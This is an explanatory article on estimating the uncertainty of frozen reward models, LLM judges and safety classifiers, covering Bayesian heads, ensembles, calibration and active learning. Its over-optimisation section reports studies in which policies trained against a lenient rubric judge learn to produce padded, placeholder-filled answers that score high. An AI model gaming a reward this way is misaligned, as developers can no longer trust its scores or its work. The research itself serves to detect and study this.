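# Post-hoc uncertainty estimation for frozen reward models, LLM judges and classifiers

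## What reward models, judges and classifiers output, and what their confidence leaves out

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for answers that people (or another AI) would probably prefer. Developers use these numbers to train language models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because human raters could never grade all the answers that training produces. An LLM judge is a large language model that writes a verdict on one or more answers, and a safety classifier gives the probability that a text belongs to some forbidden class. All three make mistakes, and their outputs usually give no reliable sign of which scores are wrong. Post-hoc uncertainty estimation tries to measure, after training, how far to trust each score. Engineers keep the network's weights frozen and fit a second, small model on its internal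 activations to make this estimate.

### From text to score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its layers turn each token into a vector, typically of thousands of numbers. A reward model usually represents the whole prompt and answer with the last layer's vector at the last token, called the embedding z. A small final layer, the head, maps z to a score r. The simplest head is linear, which means it multiplies each entry of z by a weight and adds the results, so r = θᵀz, where θ is the list of weights.

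Nobody labels r directly. Raters look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a model from the statistics of ranking, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects such choices to scores. For a prompt x and answers y and y′ it assumes

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The margin m is the difference between the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) over all comparisons, where r⁺ is the reward of the answer the rater preferred and r⁻ is the reward of the other answer.

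For a linear head, the gradient of the loss on one comparison with respect to θ is −(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻). A training step therefore moves θ along the difference between the two embeddings, scaled by the probability 1 − p that the model gives to the wrong answer. If no two answers in the training data differ along some direction of the embedding space, only initialisation or regularisation determines θ's component in that direction. Ordinary training updates the network as well as the head, which changes z, but when the network is frozen, training changes only the head.

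The loss also depends only on differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to all of those rewards changes no preference probability, and *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) concludes that the uncertainty of a single answer's reward is therefore ill-defined. This causes trouble when engineers train several heads and treat the spread of their rewards as uncertainty, because the heads may differ by a constant that affects no preference. For this reason, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, adds a penalty that pulls rewards towards zero.

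A pairwise preference model avoids the constant by reading both answers at once and returning the preference probability directly. However, it doesn't score answers individually, and ranking many answers takes many comparisons. A safety classifier reads one text at a time. Because every training text has its own label (harmful or not), the zero point of the classifier's score is fixed, and σ(r) is a probability for that text alone.

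LLM judges generate text, often long reasoning followed by a verdict, and have no reward head. Their confidence can come from the probability of the verdict token, a percentage that the judge writes on request, or the rate at which repeated runs agree. A second model can also read a judge's internal activations, just as it reads a reward model's z. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that developers use judges both to supply training rewards and to decide which models to deploy, and that the confidence judges express is systematically higher than their accuracy.

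### Two meanings of 0.77

Suppose a reward model gives one answer 2.0 and another 0.8. The margin is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77.

If the answers are two condolence messages, one short and one long, and the training data held thousands of similar pairs on which raters split roughly 77 to 23, then 0.77 is about as accurate as the estimate can get, and more labels would hardly change it. If the answers are instead two proofs in a notation that barely appeared in the training data, the head still returns a margin, because a dot product always produces a number. But other weights that fit the training comparisons equally well might have returned −0.8 or 3.2.

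The uncertainty in the condolence case is called aleatoric. It comes from real disagreement or noise in the labels, so more data would not reduce it. The proofs show epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data and would shrink with more. One way to express epistemic uncertainty is to put an interval around each reward, as *RewardUQ* does, and apply the logistic function to the smallest and largest plausible margins. With an interval of ±0.1 on both rewards, the preference probability lies between 0.73 and 0.80. With ±1, it lies between 0.31 and 0.96, which is too wide a range to establish that the first answer is preferred.

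The single figure 0.77 is the same in both cases, for a reason that a standard decomposition makes exact. Let Y be 1 if the rater prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let p_θ be the probability under one plausible set of weights θ. Then

Var(Y) = Var_θ(p_θ) + E_θ[p_θ(1 − p_θ)].

The first term on the right is epistemic (how much plausible models differ) and the second is aleatoric (how noisy the label would be even if the weights were known). For a yes-or-no label, the left side depends only on the average probability. If that average is 0.77, the left side is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.177. If every plausible head gives 0.77, all of that is aleatoric. If half of them give 0.99 and half give 0.55, the average and the total are unchanged, but about 0.048 of the total is now epistemic. A single probability therefore determines the total but not how it splits between the two terms. Entropy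 can be split the same way, with the mutual information between label and weights as the epistemic part.

The split depends on modelling choices as well as on the data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a convention, because the same variability can be labelled differently depending on the model and input features. If two groups of raters want different things, their disagreement is noise unless the model has information about who is rating, in which case it is structure the model can learn. *RewardUQ* puts all the noise into the rater's choice and treats the reward as a fixed function, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Other researchers give each answer a noisy reward instead, which flattens the logistic curve towards 0.5.

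Users can act on this distinction. Buying more labels helps with the proofs but not with the condolences. During training, a cautious developer might also discount rewards with high epistemic uncertainty, while leaving a 77–23 split alone if it reflects real disagreement.

Any confidence score can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that confidence matches observed frequency, so raters should agree with the model on 77% of the pairs to which it gives 0.77. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct verdicts above incorrect ones. If a model is right on 77% of pairs and gives 0.77 to every one, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out its mistakes. A model that gives 0.99 to every correct verdict and 0.98 to every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but it is badly overconfident in the wrong ones. A developer needs discrimination to send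 the doubtful cases to a person, and calibration to know how many of the remaining cases will be wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a model that is 95% confident in an incorrect class gives false assurance and may go unquestioned.

### Why leave the network alone

The reasons for keeping a model frozen are mostly practical. A company may already have thresholds and evaluations built around the scores of a deployed reward model or classifier, and retraining would change those scores. A post-hoc method leaves every score unchanged and adds an uncertainty estimate to it.

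Uncertainty methods also differ in how much compute they need. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the strongest uncertainty estimates in general deep learning come from training several complete networks and comparing them, which multiplies the compute needed for both training and use. Schemes that need less compute still involve every layer. *RewardUQ* compared methods on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but tested its two schemes that fine-tune the language model only up to 4 billion because they were so computationally demanding. A second model on a frozen network needs only the forward pass that produced the score. If it is simple, it can read a vector of 4,096 numbers with at most some millions of multiplications, while a network with eight billion parameters needs roughly eight billion per token.

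The drawback is that the second model receives only the embedding z, so two different texts that the network maps to the same embedding get the same uncertainty, however strange one of them is. In *RewardUQ*, the frozen-network methods did much better on embeddings from networks already tuned as reward models (on about 26 million preference pairs) than on embeddings from general-purpose language models. This favours adding uncertainty to an existing reward model, but it also shows that the approach depends heavily on what the network's earlier training encoded in z.

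### Over-optimisation

In training, unlike in the cases so far, the source of the answers changes. The language model being trained (the policy) is updated to score higher, which pushes it towards answers that the reward model overrates. The learned score is then called the proxy reward, and the better measure it stands in for is called the gold reward. Over-optimisation is when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

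The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimisation. Researchers measure how far this moves the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's answers of log(new probability / old probability). For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, let u be the share of the original policy's answers that score no higher than the one kept. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n its density is n·u^(n−1). The divergence is therefore log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], where E[log u] = −1/n. The formula gives 0.64 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

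The derivation assumes that answers practically never repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound, although much of the literature had treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a policy has two equally likely answers, so its true divergence can never exceed log 2 (about 0.69), but the formula grows without limit as n increases. When answers are long and each one is very improbable, the bound is close as long as n is not too large.

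Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and on these they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted:

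- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Both curves start at zero, rise, and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and a best-of-n curve chosen using data up to n = 1,000 also predicted results up to n = 60,000. More preference data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

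Gao and colleagues pointed out that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, harder selection would pick up more noise, but the expected gold reward would still rise with the proxy, only more slowly. The measured gold reward falls instead, so the proxy's errors must be of some other kind, perhaps larger on the outputs that optimisation favours. This matters for uncertainty estimation, but it doesn't show whether a second model could recognise those outputs.

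Recent theory links over-optimisation to scarce data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fit this form closely. Beyond a budget of about log M, further optimisation gains nothing, and going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a tenth. This is encouraging for detecting over-optimisation through epistemic uncertainty, which by definition comes from limited data. But the labels in this set-up come from the gold reward itself, at worst with random noise, so it leaves out systematic rater bias, which more comparisons would not remove.

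Proxy and gold scores also diverge when an LLM judge supplies the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and a judge (GPT-4o-mini) marked each criterion as met or not. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. They graded the answers with both the training judge and a stronger one (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that cost about twenty times as much.

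The two scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. The decline was steeper on science questions, where the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The training judge's errors were almost all too lenient. On the medical answers at step 600, it gave credit that the stronger judge withheld on 41.5% of the criteria, and withheld credit that the stronger judge gave on only 2.5%. Answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Because the judge returned only a yes or no on each criterion, the reward did not distinguish clear passes from doubtful ones.

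Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not make one curve fall while the other rises. But a bias that shifts as the policy changes could, and the stronger judge is not ground truth. Nearly every configuration was also run only once. Still, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with a different policy and a panel of three frontier models as the reference. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged their medical policy to have newly satisfied, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a stronger training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

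### Four views

Researchers disagree about what a second model on frozen embeddings could do about such errors. Some think fixed embeddings are enough if the head is probabilistic. They replace the single θ with a distribution over plausible weights, so uncertainty is high wherever the training comparisons constrain the weights only weakly. Others think confidence should be learned from labelled mistakes. *Calibrating LLM Judges* does this with a linear probe, a small model that learns to predict from a judge's activations whether the verdict is right.

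Advocates of the third view hold that the network must be trained for uncertainty, because ordinary training may place an unfamiliar text close to familiar ones in the embedding space. They constrain the network so that z preserves distances between inputs. The fourth view is that uncertainty misses errors that all plausible models share. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even strong judges preferred the trained policy to the original model when they graded by the rubric, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. This lends the fourth view some support, because if the fault lies in the rubric, judges that all apply it may agree and still be wrong.

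Some of this dispute is about measurement, since a method can do well on calibration and poorly on discrimination. The rest is empirical disagreement about whether confidence falls when the input is unlike the training data, and whether it falls when a policy has learned to write answers that the reward model overrates.

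## First view: fixed embeddings are enough if the head is made probabilistic

Pretraining on a vast body of text shapes the layers that produce a reward model's embeddings, while the head learns only from preference comparisons, which are scarce. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue that the embeddings should therefore carry over to new text much better than the head does. If that is right, most of the uncertainty that matters lies in the head, and because the head is small, engineers can estimate its uncertainty with little compute.

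Zhang and colleagues support this with other researchers' experiments. Some took a network that relied on a spurious correlation (a feature that happens to accompany the right label in the training data), froze it, and retrained only its last layer on a smaller dataset without the correlation, which made the network much more robust. Others fine-tuned language models on noisy labels from a weaker model, and the models still classified well if their last layer was trained on correct labels. In both cases the embedding held information that the original head had failed to use.

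A better head often exists for the same embedding, but the embedding may not capture everything that makes a new answer unfamiliar. The general features and the head trained on little data are also less distinct than this view implies, because reward-model training usually updates the whole network, so the preference data also shape z. That may be why the frozen-network methods in *RewardUQ* did better on networks already tuned as reward models.

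### From one head to many plausible heads

Suppose the network is frozen and the head is linear with weights θ. If d = z⁺ − z⁻ is the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected answer, the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice is σ(θᵀd). This is logistic regression with d as the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026), which applies the Bradley–Terry model to frozen embeddings of user profiles, notes that the Bayesian version reduces to Bayesian logistic regression on embedding differences. The Laplace approximation is a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of such a regression.

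It begins with a prior, a distribution that states which weights are plausible before anyone has seen a comparison. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. By Bayes' rule, the posterior (the distribution over weights given the comparisons) is proportional to the prior times the probability of the raters' choices. Its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

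J(θ) = Σ −log σ(θᵀd) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The first term is the training loss from the previous section, summed over the comparisons, and the second is a common penalty on large weights. Training with this penalty therefore already finds the peak of the posterior, θ̂. The gradient of J is −Σ(1 − p)d + λθ, where p = σ(θᵀd), and differentiating once more gives the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian:

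H = Σ w ddᵀ + λI, with w = p(1 − p) = σ′(θ̂ᵀd).

H measures how steeply J rises as the weights move away from θ̂. In a direction where J rises steeply, other weights fit the comparisons much worse, so few of them are plausible. The gradient is zero at θ̂, so a second-order Taylor expansion around that point leaves

J(θ) ≈ J(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂).

The exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, which means that the posterior is approximately Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹.

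Now take a new pair of answers whose embeddings differ by d. The margin θᵀd is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so it is also Gaussian, with mean m = θ̂ᵀd and standard deviation

s = √(dᵀH⁻¹d).

To get a single preference probability, one averages σ over this distribution of margins. The integral has no closed form. However, σ(x) is close to Φ(x√(π/8)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and the factor √(π/8) makes the two slopes equal at zero. The average of Φ over a Gaussian does have an exact formula, and converting it back gives

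averaged probability ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)).

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which uses preference data to choose among language models, avoids the conversion by using Φ instead of σ from the start. It also writes out the variance of a margin as the sum of the two rewards' variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance can matter a great deal, because two rewards may each be very uncertain due to a feature that both answers share, and this uncertainty cancels in the difference.

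The weight w is largest for comparisons where the model's prediction is least certain, falling from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The labels affect H only through θ̂. If the raters had made the opposite choice every time, θ̂ would change sign and H would stay the same. So s measures how much evidence the comparisons supply about a direction in the embedding space, whether or not that evidence is correct.

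Restricting the Hessian to the last layer avoids two problems that Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. The Hessian of a whole network has as many entries as the square of the number of parameters, and it may not describe a peak, because some directions can curve the wrong way. For a linear head, H is much smaller, and it is always positive definite when λ is above zero. An embedding of 4,096 numbers gives an H with about 17 million entries. Inverting it takes on the order of 70 billion multiplications, roughly what a network with eight billion parameters needs for nine tokens. This has to be done only once, and each new pair then takes about 17 million multiplications. If nobody stored the embeddings of the training comparisons, running the network to obtain them usually takes more compute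 than the inversion.

### Two pairs with the same margin

To see what the method adds, suppose the embedding has two entries. In each of about 943 training comparisons, the two answers differ by one unit in the first entry and have the same second entry. Raters prefer the answer with the higher first entry 88% of the time. Let λ be 1.

The fitted head is then θ̂ ≈ (2, 0). The first weight is about 2 because σ(2) ≈ 0.88. No comparison gives information about the second weight, so it stays at the prior mean of zero. Each comparison has w ≈ 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.105, so together they add about 99 to the first diagonal entry of H. The prior adds 1 to both diagonal entries, giving H ≈ diag(100, 1). The standard deviations of the two weights are therefore 0.1 and 1.

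Consider two new pairs, one with difference (1, 0) and the other with difference (1, 3):

| Test difference | Margin m | Standard deviation s | σ(m) | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | √(1/100) = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | √(1/100 + 9) ≈ 3.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The original head gives both pairs the same margin and the same probability. The averaged probability is lower for the second pair because its answers differ mostly along an axis with no comparisons in the training data.

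Averaging over a Laplace approximation can change how confident a verdict is, but it can't reverse the verdict. The divisor √(1 + πs²/8) is positive, so the adjusted margin keeps its sign, and as s grows the probability approaches 0.5 without crossing it. The same holds for the exact integral, because a Gaussian centred above zero puts more weight on positive margins than on the matching negative ones. If s were equal for all pairs, averaging would not change their order of confidence either. Any gain in discrimination therefore has to come from s being larger on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

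The 0.72 in the example also depends heavily on the prior. There are no data on axis 2, so the uncertainty there comes entirely from the prior, and s is close to 3/√λ. At the same margin of 2, the averaged probability would be about 0.85 with λ = 10 and about 0.58 with λ = 0.1. Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out comparisons will help little if those comparisons also vary only along axis 1.

With a linear head, confidence also stays high however far an answer moves along a well-covered axis. For a difference of (10, 0), the margin is 20 and s is only 1.0, so the averaged probability is practically 1, even though no training difference was longer than one unit. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which in this example would push the policy's answers along axis 1, where the reward rises.

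### Leaving out the weights

The Bayesian head in *RewardUQ* simplifies H by summing ddᵀ without the weights w, as did earlier work on active learning (using the model to choose which comparisons people label). The weights depend on θ̂, so the full formula requires a new sum over every comparison whenever new labels change θ̂. Without the weights, each new comparison adds one term to the existing sum.

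Leaving out w, which is never more than 1/4, multiplies the data's contribution by at least four. This at least halves s in directions where the data dominate the prior. In the example, the first entry of H becomes 944 instead of 100, and s for the difference (1, 0) falls from 0.1 to 0.033. For (1, 3), s stays at 3.0 because that value comes from the prior. The ratio between the two values of s therefore grows from 30 to 92.

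*RewardUQ* sets the width of its intervals by multiplying each standard deviation by a common factor. This can compensate for a uniform change of scale, but not one that varies by direction. For comparisons with a margin of 5, w is 0.0066, so dropping it exaggerates their contribution about 150 times. The unweighted formula will therefore be most overconfident in directions where the training comparisons had large margins.

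### AdvPO's confidence width

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar formula from the theory of bandits, problems in which an algorithm learns by choosing options and observing their payoffs. Their method AdvPO trains a policy against a pessimistic version of the reward, and it takes the uncertainty of an answer's reward to be

U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + Σ eeᵀ.

Here e is the paper's symbol for the embedding z, and the sum runs over both answers in every training comparison. The paper proves that, with probability 1 − δ, the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most U plus a constant. The factor b depends on the data and grows as δ shrinks.

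The proof first bounds the error in the head. With high probability, the learned weights θ̂ lie within a distance b of the ideal weights θ*, where the distance is √((θ* − θ̂)ᵀM(θ* − θ̂)). Errors increase this distance more in directions where many embeddings lie. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |eᵀ(θ* − θ̂)| ≤ b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), which is the first part of the bound.

The constant covers the layers below the head, where the theorem needs strong assumptions. The network must be infinitely wide, and its neural tangent kernel must be positive definite. This kernel compares two inputs by taking the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. In an infinitely wide network with a suitable initialisation, the kernel stays essentially fixed during training, so the network behaves like a linear model with those gradients as its features. Positive definiteness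 means that no training input's gradient is a linear combination of the others, so the network can fit any labels. Zhang and colleagues defend these assumptions by citing earlier work that used similar ones to explain how language models respond to fine-tuning.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the true reward is a linear function of the embedding plus a term for the error in the lower layers, and the constant is an upper limit on that term. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant because it doesn't affect comparisons between the uncertainty of two answers. But the error can still vary between answers below that limit. If the embedding represents one answer well and another badly, U doesn't reflect the difference. The theorem assumes the first view's central claim, that errors in the embedding matter much less than errors in the head.

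M also differs from H in that it sums the embeddings themselves rather than the differences between them. Suppose every training pair in the two-axis example has embeddings (0.5, 3) and (−0.5, 3), where the second entry reflects something about the prompt that both answers share. Every difference is still (1, 0), so H remains diag(100, 1), but M is about diag(470, 17,000). For a new answer with embedding (1, 3), the square root in AdvPO's formula is about 0.05, but 3.0 with H⁻¹ in place of M⁻¹. Axis 2 counts as well covered under M because so many training answers had a 3 there, although no rater compared two answers that differed on it.

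Data like these are also a problem for the first step of the proof. Each training comparison has the same probability under the head (2, 0) as under (2, 5), so no number of such comparisons could show which head is right. Yet the distance between the two heads, measured with M, is about 650. Zhang and colleagues take their bound on the head from a result about bandits in which each option has its own observed payoff. Pairwise labels depend instead on the difference between two embeddings, so a matrix built from those differences would suit the argument better.

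M also omits the weights w. The proof compensates by dividing by κ, the smallest slope of the preference probability near the ideal weights. The slope is 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.0066 at a margin of 5, so a value of b calculated from the theory could be very large. Zhang and colleagues instead tuned b², trying 1, 5, 10 and 15 to find a value that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. In practice, U is a relative measure of how far an embedding lies from the training embeddings, rather than an interval that contains the true reward with known probability.

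The computation is light, since engineers can invert M in advance and each answer then takes about d² multiplications for an embedding of d numbers. But both M and H require the reward model's training comparisons, which are often unavailable when the model comes from a third party, as Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method needs only the head and a group of the policy's answers to the same prompt. For each answer, they calculate the size of the smallest change in the head's weights that would move its reward from above the group's average to below it, or the reverse. This equals the gap between the answer's reward and the average reward, divided by the distance between the answer's embedding and the average embedding.

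The method of Ono and colleagues identifies answers whose ranking is fragile. Because it doesn't use the training data, it can't show whether that data supported the ranking. A change of length ε in the head's weights can shift a margin by up to ε times the length of d. In the two-axis example, that limit is the same for a difference of (3, 0), along the axis with 943 comparisons, as for (0, 3), along the axis with none.

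### Ensembles, epinets and Gaussian processes

Ensembles of heads avoid the algebra. Engineers run the frozen network once, pass z to several small, separately trained heads, and use the standard deviation of their rewards to measure uncertainty. K heads need K times the storage and computation of one head, but this is usually far less than running the network requires. The heads in *RewardUQ* are multi-layer perceptrons, small networks with at least one layer between input and output, so the reward can be a nonlinear function of z.

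Something has to make the trained heads differ. Linear heads with the usual penalty on large weights all reach the same solution, because their loss has a single minimum. In the two-axis example, every head would end at (2, 0) wherever it started, so the ensemble would give zero uncertainty on both test pairs. Perceptron heads can settle in different minima, but a penalty that pulls all their weights towards zero still removes much of their initial variety.

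*RewardUQ* therefore penalises each head for moving away from its random starting weights. This lets the heads move closer together on weights that the data determine, while each keeps its initial values for the rest. If linear heads in the example start from random draws of the prior, their second weights keep a spread of 1, which matches the Laplace result. Their first weights have a spread of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for Laplace, because a head that starts one unit higher finishes only a hundredth of a unit higher. Random starting points reproduce the uncertainty of the prior but not the uncertainty from having a finite sample of labels. Training each head on its own random resample of the comparisons, as some researchers do, would restore most of the missing spread.

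The other penalty in *RewardUQ* pulls rewards towards zero by adding a multiple of (r⁺ + r⁻)² to the loss for each training pair. Because it depends only on the sum of the two rewards, it can centre them without constraining the margin between them.

Another approach is to train one head that can produce many reward functions. An epistemic neural network takes a random index as an extra input, and each index value gives a different reward for the same answer. An ensemble is a special case in which the index picks which head to use. An epinet is a small network of this kind attached to a larger one. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained such a head on frozen embeddings from Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. They minimised the preference loss averaged over random index values, plus a penalty for moving away from the initial weights.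 Before training, drawing an index amounts to drawing a reward function from a prior, and the penalty preserves some of that variety afterwards. To estimate uncertainty, they draw several indices and compute the variance of the resulting rewards, which takes one pass through the head per draw.

Gaussian processes dispense with the head. They assume that answers with similar embeddings have similar rewards, where a function called a kernel defines similarity. Zhang and colleagues tried this as an alternative to their own formula, with the most common kernel, exp(−‖e − e′‖²/2l²), which falls towards zero once two embeddings are much further apart than the length l. If k is the list of similarities between a new embedding and the stored ones, K the matrix of similarities among the stored ones, and v the noise variance, the uncertainty is

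variance = 1 − kᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹k.

An embedding far from all the stored points in any direction has k close to zero, so its variance returns to the prior value of 1. This avoids the linear head's overconfidence far out along a well-covered axis. Replacing the kernel with an inner product turns the process into Bayesian linear regression and brings the overconfidence back.

Fitting a Gaussian process to T points takes on the order of T³ operations and stores T² similarities. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 randomly chosen training points, which means 8 billion operations and 4 million similarities. For 100,000 points, it would be 10¹⁵ operations and 10 billion similarities. The variance formula doesn't include the rewards, so the variance, like M, measures how close an answer lies to other answers in the training data, regardless of which answers raters compared. Zhang and colleagues kept their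 own formula as the main method because of how it and the Gaussian process behaved during policy training.

Cercola and colleagues compared the time and memory needed by a Gaussian process and by a Laplace approximation on a network's last layer. The task was to find the minimum of a standard test function using only pairwise comparisons. In two dimensions, the Gaussian process completed 850 queries on average within the ten-hour limit. In ten dimensions, it ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the Laplace version completed all 4,000. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a 650-by-650 matrix takes only a few megabytes and the memory failure must have come from something else in the implementation.

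### Choosing which answers to compare

Much of the evidence that these uncertainties are useful comes from active learning. If s is high for the pairs whose labels would be most informative, having raters label those pairs should produce a better reward model for the same number of labels.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested this with simulated raters. Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and an algorithm selected two of them to compare. A reward model, built on the much larger Gemini Pro and fitted to human preference data, then chose between the two. The researchers updated the head after every 32 comparisons. To measure progress, they had the head pick the best of the sampled answers to new prompts and calculated how often the simulated rater preferred its pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

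Choosing pairs at random needed the most comparisons to reach a high win rate. Favouring answers with high predicted reward did better, and was the best strategy Dwaracherla and colleagues found that used no uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling did much better than both. It draws a random index and takes the answer with the highest reward under it, then draws more indices until a different answer has the highest reward. Raters therefore compare two answers that could each plausibly be the best. Picking the pair with the most uncertain preference did worse than double Thompson sampling. They suggest this is because it uses labels on answers that the model already rates as poor, where more precision doesn't help.

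These results show that a small head on frozen embeddings can produce useful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Thompson sampling can benefit from any reasonable variety among plausible reward functions, so the results don't establish that the estimates are calibrated.

Cercola and colleagues did a similar experiment with last-layer Laplace. They built their reward model from the language model Pythia-70M and used another reward model, PairRM, in place of human raters. They applied the Laplace approximation to the head, which has about 512 parameters. To form each pair, they sampled a head from the posterior and picked the answer it scored highest. They chose the second answer with a score that combined how strong a competitor it was and how uncertain the model was about which of the two would win, weighted by a parameter α.

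With 1,400 comparisons and three runs, the best mixture (α = 0.5) reached an average accuracy of 0.597 on new pairs, against 0.561 for random selection. Every tested value of α beat random selection. With 3,500 comparisons and a single run, the best accuracy was 0.635, against 0.549 for random selection. It came from α = 1, which chooses the rival by strength alone. Choosing the rival by uncertainty alone gave 0.587, which agrees with what Dwaracherla and colleagues found about seeking uncertainty for its own sake.

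The evidence is thin, however. With 500 test pairs, each run's accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the random baseline was slightly less accurate with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, which suggests that runs vary considerably. Cercola and colleagues also updated the last two layers (about 6 million parameters) as labels came in, so the embeddings were not fully frozen. They describe the Laplace estimates as calibrated but measured only accuracy in the language-model experiment.

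### Calibration of text-embedding models

Lim, Noh and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Embedding Convolution*, measured calibration on models that turn texts into embeddings for search. They fitted a Laplace approximation to the last layer of three existing models, treating the published weights as the peak of the posterior. The last layer produces the embedding itself, so each text gets a Gaussian distribution over embeddings instead of a single vector. To compare two texts, they calculate the mean and variance s² of the similarity and divide the mean by √(1 + πs²/8), the same correction as for preferences. They kept only the diagonal of H to save computation, which ignores correlations between weights.

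They then measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and observed frequency, on a yes-or-no task built from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages:

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, with Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.063 | 0.036 |
| BGE | 0.067 | 0.042 |
| GTE | 0.077 | 0.043 |

The error fell by between 37% and 44% without retraining the networks. The error of a combination of the three models, which gives each model less weight on texts where it is uncertain, fell from 0.075 to 0.032.

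Lower ECE alone doesn't show that the approximation assigns more uncertainty to the right texts. Dividing all of an overconfident model's scores by the same number can also lower ECE, but it leaves the ranking of cases by confidence unchanged. An ablation by Lim and colleagues gives some evidence that the variances differ between texts in a useful way. On a small multilingual search task, replacing the corrected similarity with a plain one reduced a measure of how well confidence tracked retrieval success from 91.0% to 82.5%. That is encouraging for last-layer Laplace on a frozen network, but search requires a model to recognise relevant passages, while reward models have to predict human preferences between two answers that are usually both relevant.

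## Second view: confidence should be learned from labelled mistakes

A developer who relies on a judge usually wants to know the probability that a given verdict is right. Advocates of the second view estimate that probability directly. They collect verdicts, label each one right or wrong, and fit a small model that predicts the label from the judge's score or activations. They need no prior or posterior over weights.

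A model fitted to labelled mistakes can put a verdict's chance of being right at 0.3, which makes the opposite verdict more likely to be right. A Laplace approximation cannot do this, because it pulls a preference probability towards 0.5 but never past it. The fitted model can also detect systematic errors that a Laplace approximation misses, such as a preference for long answers that thousands of training comparisons support. However, it merges the two kinds of uncertainty. An estimate of 0.6 might mean that raters split 60 to 40 on such answers, or that they agree and the judge is wrong 40% of the time.

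### From score to probability

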